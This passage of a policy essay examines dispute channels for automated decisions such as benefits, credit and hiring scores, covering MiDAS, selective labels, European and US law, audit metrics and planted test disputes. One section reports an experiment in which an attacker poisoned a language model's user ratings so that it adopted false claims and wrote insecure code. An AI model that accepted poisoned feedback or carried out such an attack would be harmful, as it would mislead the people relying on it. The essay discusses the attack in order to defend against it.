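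The 93% in that title, the best-known figure about MiDAS, comes from an early review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. According to the Associated Press (2017), that review covered more than 20,000 cases handled solely by computer. If those cases are among the 40,195 in the later total, the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the rest. An operator that checks part of a batch and applies the result to the whole batch should therefore choose the cases at random.

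A lawsuit reached far fewer people than the review. It alleged that the state had seized paychecks and tax refunds without due process, and Michigan's Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. The state announced a \$20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022), which won final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The claimants' lawyers say more than 3,000 people can share the money (*Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*).

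Both remedies may have missed some people. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that the agency had also used MiDAS to re-examine claims from the six years before 2013. An operator should search for everyone whose case went through the faulty rule, whatever the date of the claim.

A search for others affected by the same fault will also turn up people who gained from it. The operator should correct their future payments, but demanding money back years later from someone who didn't lie can do more harm than the original error.

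### Looking for patterns in disputes

An operator often sees only that disputes are coming in and has to work out whether they share a cause. Counting them isn't enough to tell. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts mix together how often a system does harm, how many people use it and how willing they are to report.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system assessed. Suppose people under 25 make up 10% of a bank's applicants and 20% of those who dispute, a ratio of 2. They may complain more readily, but if they file at most 1.25 times as many disputes per wrong rejection as applicants in general, wrong rejections must be at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times as common among them. The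 test runs continuously as reports arrive, and it requires stronger evidence when it compares more groups, to limit false alarms.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Their preferred version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 in March 2021, after 61 reports. They also simulated reports from rejected mortgage applicants at three large lenders. On average, the test first flagged a group after about 400 to 640 reports, depending on who they assumed would report. In the groups it flagged, rejections of people with healthy debt levels were about 1.7 times as common as average.

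The weak point is the 1.25, which an operator can't observe and an organised group can exceed just by filing more disputes. An alarm should therefore start an investigation but shouldn't change anyone's score.

### Why disputes make poor training data

Upheld disputes give an operator a biased sample of its model's mistakes to train on, because the operator knows the right answer only for people who disputed. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime but not whether a detained one would have. In a dispute channel, the people being scored select themselves. Those who file tend to be more persistent or better advised than the rest, and hardly anyone disputes a result that is too favourable.

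For example, suppose a benefits agency's model approves claims that score 60 or more. Of 1,000 claims that score 55 to 59, 40% really qualify, and of 1,000 that score 50 to 54, 30% do. If wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, the agency is right to reject both bands. As in the first example of the accuracy condition, 30% of the wrongly rejected people dispute and 80% of them win, while 4% of the rightly rejected dispute and 5% of them win. The agency could estimate how many claims in each band qualify in several ways:

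| What the agency counts | Scores 50–54 | Scores 55–59 |
|---|---|---|
| True share that qualify | 30% | 40% |
| Upheld disputes only | 100% | 100% |
| All decided disputes | 62% | 68% |
| All claims, treating undisputed rejections as right | 7% | 10% |
| Disputes plus a random sample of the rest | 28% | 38% |

If the agency retrains only on upheld disputes, all its examples from these bands are claims that should have passed, so the cut-off drops to 50 or lower. At 50, the agency approves all 2,000 claims, including 1,300 that don't qualify. Of the 700 people who do qualify, 168 had already won their disputes, so the new cut-off corrects 532 errors and adds about 1,300.

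Including the disputes that people lost doesn't solve the problem, because most claims in both bands still seem to qualify. As people in lower bands dispute their rejections, the cut-off keeps falling until it reaches scores at which fewer than one claim in six qualifies. Treating every undisputed rejection as correct instead makes too few claims seem to qualify. Even a band in which 80% of claims qualified would seem to have only 19%.

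The estimates also depend on who files. When filing is easy and people are coached, so that 40% of those rightly rejected file disputes and 15% of those disputes succeed, the 68% in the table falls to 37%, even though the same claims still qualify.

To get a reliable estimate, the agency needs to check some of the people who didn't dispute. Let $N$ be the number of rejected claims in a band, $u$ the number of upheld disputes, $n$ the number of undisputed rejections, and $r$ the share of a random sample of those that turn out to be wrong. The share of claims that qualify is then about

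$$\frac{u + n\,r}{N}.$$

For scores of 55 to 59, $u$ is 97, $n$ is 856 and $r$ should be near 33%, so an estimated 38% of claims qualify. Checking 100 undisputed claims makes this estimate accurate to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to show that most claims in the band don't qualify. The method also works when disputes surge, because new filers move from the undisputed group to the disputed one and affect the estimate only if reviewers misjudge them.

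Statisticians often correct for a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are rare in it, but this can't help with kinds of people who never appear. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the data include everything relevant about each person. They suggest filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree.

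Retraining on selected cases can lead to the worst outcome the model allows. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) describe two hypothetical groups of applicants who would all repay their loans. The larger group makes up 90% of the population, and the model cannot rate it above the smaller one. With complete data, the model would rate both groups equally. But if the lender starts with any preference for the smaller group, it lends only to that group and sees them all repay. Retraining then raises the smaller group's rating as far as possible and lowers the larger group's.

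The paper's remedy is to set a plausible range for the share of rejected people who would have repaid, and to train the model for the worst case within that range. In a lending simulation, this performed almost as well as training with complete data. The trained model gets closer to the right one as the range narrows, and a random sample is a good way to narrow it.

### How organised users can teach a system

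Some people submit corrections to change the model on purpose. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes spammers who reported masses of spam as "not spam" so that Gmail's filter would learn to let it through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In a group discussion for *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), a moderator liked the idea of letting online communities correct a model that detects hate speech, but warned that some would "flag everything they don't agree as not hateful".

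Researchers call such coordination algorithmic collective action. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), a group of users agrees on how to edit its data before a platform trains on everyone's. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested this on a music recommender by inserting one song into randomly chosen playlists. The model recommended the song more often, while other users' recommendations barely changed. An operator that watches only average performance could easily miss this change. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on how much several groups acting at once can influence a classifier, and confirm them on synthetic and US Census data.

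People may coordinate their disputes for honest reasons. For example, delivery drivers may organise if a system keeps misjudging them and nobody listened when they complained individually. Coordination is a reason to check their claims, but not to punish them.

Language models can also learn falsehoods from users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate the replies but not write the replies. They trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about imaginary creatures, the model chose the attacker's false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterward, depending on the attacker's prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

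Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the honest ratings mostly concern other subjects, so they don't contradict the false ones.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claims appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers after the ordinary 10% attack. Training on pairs of replies instead also reduced the effect. The models are small and old, and commercial developers may filter ratings in ways the experiment didn't include. Still, the results are a good reason not to train an AI reviewer on ratings from the people it scores.

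Upheld disputes are harder to poison than ratings, because a reviewer has to agree with each one. But this protection disappears when a dispute is upheld by default, such as when a lender or platform doesn't answer in time, because no reviewer has judged whether the assessment was right.

### When a dispute may change the model

**The operator should correct the person's case at once, but change the model only after a check that doesn't depend on who disputed.** A false claim that fools one reviewer then changes one result and doesn't spread to everyone else's. The procedure could work like this:

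1. **Record why each dispute succeeded.** Separate wrong facts, errors of judgement and faulty rules. Keep cases won by default out of the training data.
2. **Use disputes to decide where to look.** If many successful disputes concern self-employed people, check self-employed people.
3. **Check a random sample.** Include undisputed rejections and approvals, and don't tell the reviewers which cases people disputed. Combine the results as in the formula above.
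4. **Cap each source's influence.** Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples one user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight. The cap should be a number, not a share of the data. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were less than 1% of the total. Count firms with the same owners as one source.
5. **Compare the old and new models.** Run both on the same recent cases and on a fixed set that humans have marked. Break the results down by group, since a good average can hide a change that affects only a few people.
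6. **Keep the old model ready.** Introduce the new one for a small share of cases first. If it proves faulty, restore the old one and reassess everybody the new one scored.

The comparison in step 5 can mislead if the marked set is out of date or doesn't include an attacker's target. The fresh random sample in step 3 reduces both risks, but a small sample can still miss a change that affects very few people.

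An operator can stop a plainly broken system without taking a random sample. If its own records confirm that data are missing, as in Michigan, it should suspend the automatic decisions that depend on those data and send urgent cases to humans. It should check the records itself first, because otherwise people could switch off a sound rule by filing enough false disputes.

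## Overseeing the channel: legal duties, measurements and tests

Someone outside the operator has to be able to tell whether a dispute channel works. What they can demand depends partly on the rights the law gives people who dispute an assessment. The laws below differ on this, but at most they entitle a person to a review by someone with the power to change the decision.

| Law | Reasons | Corrected data | Human review |
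|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes, if a computer decided alone |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Yes, on request, for high-risk systems | No | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes, after a bad result | Facts but not scores | If "commercially reasonable" |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes, on request | Only under the state's general privacy law | An opt-out or an appeal, with exceptions |
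| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A notice that a report counted against the person | Yes, and the bureau deletes what nobody verifies | No |

The Digital Services Act sets separate duties for online platforms.

### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. An operator may use them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, as benefits agencies often do, that law must contain the safeguards.

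The operator normally has a month to answer. It may refuse or charge for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, for example because someone keeps repeating them, but it has to prove that they are.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, a credit bureau can owe someone a human review even when it was the lender that refused the loan.

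In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. Aisha's bank could do this by telling her that a ratio of 45% would also have failed. A firm that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

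An operator can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision. Under European regulators' guidance, the decision still counts as solely automated if that person routinely applies the AI's score without influencing the result.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses a person's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to a correction or review.

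The article's start date is less certain. The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act didn't change the general start date of 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems like these. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so an operator could argue that the right covers nothing until December 2027. It would be safer for operators to assume the August 2026 date.

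### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). It covers automated tools that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, education, housing, loans and public benefits.

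When someone is turned down or gets much worse terms, the operator has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can have wrong facts corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". They can also ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, and must not simply default to the tool's output. The Act excludes at least some fraud-prevention tools, so someone flagged as a fraudster may have fewer rights than someone rated a bad risk.

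Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, and most companies get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside \$46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job. In credit reporting, two of the three bureaus gave people much less relief after federal enforcement weakened, so rights like these may not help people much if nobody has time to enforce them.

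The attorney general also has to write detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft from the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026), which the office has since revised, required operators to give the main reasons for a decision, name every source of data and disclose any factor that led to automatic refusal, such as a credit score of 580. An operator that refused someone because of missing information had to say what was missing, but didn't have to accept that information until the person requested a human review. Human reviewers, the busiest people in the channel, would then have to handle cases that a clerk could settle with one document.

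Under the same draft, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, employers could ask for documents to support a correction if they explained why they needed them. Where possible, they would also have to suspend the decision until they had corrected the data. The suspension protects an employee about to lose a job over a wrong record, but it also lets someone with an accurate record delay the decision by making a false request. A quick check with whoever supplied the record would limit that delay.

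The October draft would make operators disclose a person's final score on request. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer the model. The worry is reasonable, since a score reveals more than a yes or no and applicants can pool their scores. But without the score, someone who missed the cut-off by one point can't tell that a small correction would change the result.

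The Chamber also objects to the draft's presumption that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same conclusion. A reviewer may well agree with a tool for independent reasons. An employer could avoid the presumption by having people decide before they see the output, which also makes them less likely to defer to the tool.

California's rules start on the same day but cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to larger businesses and certain data-heavy ones, and only when a tool replaces human decision-making. People can ask how the tool used their information and what it produced. The business must also either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it. It doesn't have to do either when it uses a tool solely to judge how well job applicants would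 perform, provided that the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant may therefore be able to find out why they were rejected but not to appeal.

### Treating hiring scores as credit reports

Some job applicants are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act instead. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for large employers. They say that Eightfold collects data from sources such as social media profiles and gives applicants no chance to correct mistakes (Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026)). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it supplies software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that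 the Act covers such hiring scores, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025.

If the applicants won, they would have the same kind of rights over Eightfold's files that Dora has over her credit report, but they couldn't demand a new score or make the employer reconsider their applications. It is less clear whether they could get the software's labels deleted. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that Eightfold's software labels people as, for example, a "team player" or an "introvert". Nobody can verify such a label, so the Act's default rule seems to require its deletion, but a court that accepts only "objective and verifiable" errors might let Eightfold keep it.

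### Individual rights or system-wide audits?

Colorado's repealed AI law would have required companies to assess the impact of their systems. Its replacement drops that duty and relies mainly on notices and individual rights, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Earlier American proposals mostly favoured audits and impact assessments over a right to contest.

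Supporters of an individual right argue that being able to challenge a decision with serious effects is a basic part of the rule of law, and that this should apply to companies as well as governments because companies now make many such decisions. Copyright complaints and credit card disputes show that private businesses can handle challenges quickly and in large numbers. The GDPR shows that one law can include both individual rights and system-wide duties. Supporters accept that the right does little good if people don't know that a machine judged them or why, or if the reviewer trusts the machine too much.

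One argument for audits instead is that most wronged people never dispute their assessments, as in Michigan, especially if they have little time or money. Another is that a successful appeal leaves a bad rule in place for everybody else.

Audits can direct reviewers to likely mistakes without waiting for complaints. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that changes a candidate's sex, race or age to that of the favoured group, scores the candidate again and checks whether the decision changes. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the candidates it counted as harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose by group. This overstates what the method would achieve in practice, because harm is defined as a changed decision in the method's own test. The data also covered incomes and criminal risk, not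 real hiring. The method can't find cases such as a mistyped debt or a vegan with thalassaemia.

Disputes and audits can complement each other, as the first example of the accuracy condition shows. Of 100,000 rejections, 5,000 were wrong, and reviewing 5,300 disputes corrected 1,200 of them. Checking 5,300 rejections at random would have found only about 265 errors. Disputes found more because they led reviewers to people who knew something was wrong. But if one bad rule had caused 2,000 of the errors, a random sample of 1,000 rejections would have contained about 20 of these, enough to expose the rule and let the operator correct all 2,000.

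Reviewing individual cases also takes staff time. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) told Colorado that giving people the same right to human review for routine decisions as for being fired or rejected would leave less attention for serious cases. The group's members would save money if the state agreed, but the point is sound. An operator could let people correct facts in any decision, reserve human review for serious decisions, and check a random sample of the rest.

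### What to measure

Proving that a procedure is careless may not be enough to change it. The law firm Orrick (2025) describes a CFPB lawsuit against a credit bureau that allegedly copied lenders' answers to disputes and ignored other relevant information. The court dismissed those claims because the agency hadn't shown that the practice led to inaccurate reports. It let a separate claim about the reappearance of deleted entries proceed, because a wrong entry can itself be a harm. An overseer therefore needs to measure results as well as inspect procedures.

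To estimate the error rate, an auditor should check a random sample of assessments, including favourable ones, against independent records. If 50 of 1,000 are wrong, the error rate is 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. This average can hide a much higher rate in one group. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, for example, an error rate of 23% for them and 3% for everybody else still averages 5%. If auditors wrongly fault 3% of correct assessments, a true error rate of 1% will appear to be about 4%, so a second auditor should check every error that the first one finds.

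**The overseer should recheck a random sample of the disputes that reviewers granted and another of those they refused.** A single accuracy figure can make a useless reviewer look good. When only 1% of rejections are wrong, about 93% of the disputes in the earlier example come from people who were rightly rejected. A reviewer who refused every dispute without reading it would therefore be right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the reviewer in the example. The useful figures are the share of wrong assessments that reviewers leave in place and the share of right ones that they overturn. Neither figure covers people who never filed a dispute, because they appear only in the random sample of assessments.

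Equal dispute rates can hide a difference between groups in how many errors go undisputed. Suppose a bank rejects 5,000 graduates and 5,000 people without degrees, and 100 people in each group dispute. If a random sample shows that 2% of the graduates' rejections were wrong and 10% of the others', the people without degrees had about five times as many wrong rejections but filed the same number of disputes. But a sample of 1,000 rejections may contain only 50 wrong ones, too few to compare several groups reliably. Many operators also don't record facts such as ethnicity, so the overseer may have to estimate them from, say, where people live.

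**Time to decision.** The average time for decided disputes leaves out those still open. If a channel decides 90 disputes in ten days each and leaves ten open for a year, the average is ten days. The overseer should measure the share still open at the deadline, counting from the day the person first filed, because an operator could otherwise restart the count by asking for another document. Short times can also be a bad sign, since an operator can decide disputes quickly by not reading them.

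**Repeat filings.** Someone who files three times about the same assessment may be a cheat hoping for a careless reviewer, or may, like Rebecca Sheppard, have sent documents that the bureaus didn't address. A careful recheck of repeated disputes helps to tell the two apart. If many of the disputes were right, the problem is the first review. A low number of repeat filings may mean only that the operator blocks second attempts or that people have given up.

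**Granted disputes that later prove false.** A lender may discover only after a default that the borrower won a dispute with a forged payslip. The number of such cases found depends on how hard anyone looks. If an operator granted 1,390 disputes, audited 100 of them and found 14 undeserved, the right figure is 14% of those audited, not 1% of all those granted. Some of the 14 people will have made honest mistakes, so the overseer should count proven forgeries separately.

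A high rate of disputes refused as abuse may mean many people are cheating or many are being falsely accused, as with the fraud returns to the CFPB. The overseer should recheck a random sample of these disputes and ask how many of the people accused could challenge the label.

### Who should count the abuse

Suppose investigating a complaint costs a credit bureau \$10 and dismissing it as abusive costs nothing. Of 10,000 complaints, 3,000 really are abusive. If the bureau labels 6,000 as abusive, it saves \$60,000 instead of \$30,000. It can then publish an abuse rate of 60% and use it to ask the regulator for stricter filing rules, which would save it more money. This can happen without anyone lying if a manager accepts weak signs of abuse, such as similar wording in two letters, and has no reason to check whether they indicate abuse.

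A claims firm that earns a share of successful disputes, or a dispute body that earns a fee for each case, has a reason to find little abuse. Whoever counts the abuse should therefore earn the same whatever the total. A regulator could choose the auditor, pay a fixed fee from a charge on all operators, and draw the samples itself, since an operator could leave out its worst cases.

### Planted disputes

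An auditor who rechecks real disputes may not know the truth either. An overseer can avoid this problem by planting disputes with known answers, some justified and some not, and seeing how the reviewers handle them.

For disputes about facts, the overseer could create test people in the operator's system and put a wrong debt in some of their files. It would then file true disputes to remove the wrong debts, with realistic proof that the issuer will confirm, and false disputes to remove correct debts, with forged documents. For disputes about judgement, it can use essays that several experts have marked independently and agreed on. A few senior managers need to know about the test. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. The overseer needs legal permission to use forged documents, and should reverse every result afterwards so that no fake record reaches a real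 lender.

The size of the test depends on how precise the answer has to be. If a reviewer grants a share $p$ of disputes, a test with $n$ planted disputes will usually measure that share to within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A test needs 246 true disputes to measure a grant rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, and 292 false disputes to measure a grant rate of about 5% to within 2.5 points.

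Splitting a test almost evenly between true and false disputes, as these figures would, can waste much of it. In the earlier example where filing is easy but reviewers wrongly grant only 5% of undeserved disputes, about 1,500 wronged people and 38,000 others file. Misjudging the grant rate for true disputes by five points changes the estimated number of corrections by 75. Misjudging the rate for false disputes by only 2.5 points changes the estimated number of new errors by 950. A better test would plant 100 true disputes and 440 false ones. The estimates would then be about 1,080 to 1,320 errors corrected and about 1,130 to 2,670 added. These ranges overlap slightly, but the channel very likely does more harm than good. At ten minutes each, the 540 planted disputes would take reviewers about 90 hours.

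Regular tests need fewer cases if they only have to detect a large change. With 140 false disputes in each of two tests, the overseer has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongly granted disputes from 5% to 15%, like the one that coaching caused in the earlier example.

The operator can also use the true disputes to test its abuse labels. If it labels five of 100 as abusive, it probably mislabels many honest people's disputes too. Even if it labels none as abusive, the real rate of mislabelling could be as high as 3%.

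Planted disputes show how reviewers treat the disputes they receive, but not who files or who gives up. Real cheats may use tricks that the testers haven't thought of, so the overseer should copy forgeries from recent cases and change them each time. Because testers write better than many honest people, some true disputes should have spelling mistakes, a missing page or a confused account of events. The overseer can measure how much reviewers reward good writing by filing the same true dispute once in clumsy English and once in the polished style of an AI tool, then comparing the results.

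### A checklist for judging a channel

The questions about random samples and planted disputes matter most because, without good answers, nobody can tell whether the rest of the channel works.

| What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Can people see the facts and main reasons behind their assessment? | They get only a verdict or an unexplained code |
| Can they dispute the facts, the judgement and the rule? | Nobody who reads disputes can get a rule changed |
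| Is the first dispute free and short? | People need money, a lawyer or an AI tool |
| How do reviewers check evidence? | They judge documents by their appearance |
| Who reviews judgements? | The original decision-maker, or a model that people can argue with |
| What happens if nobody answers in time? | The operator wins, or true records disappear for good |
| Who tells others about a correction? | The person has to find everyone who saw the old result |
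| Does the operator look for other people with the same error? | Only those who complained get a remedy |
| What is the error rate in a random sample? | The operator quotes its overturn rate instead |
| How often do reviewers wrongly refuse, and how often do they wrongly grant? | There is only one accuracy figure |
| Which wronged people don't file? | The operator counts only those who do |
| Who checks the abuse labels? | The organisation that saves money by applying them |
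| Has an outsider planted true and false disputes in the past year? | The operator chose the test cases itself |
| Who can force the operator to fix a fault? | A regulator without staff, and nobody else |
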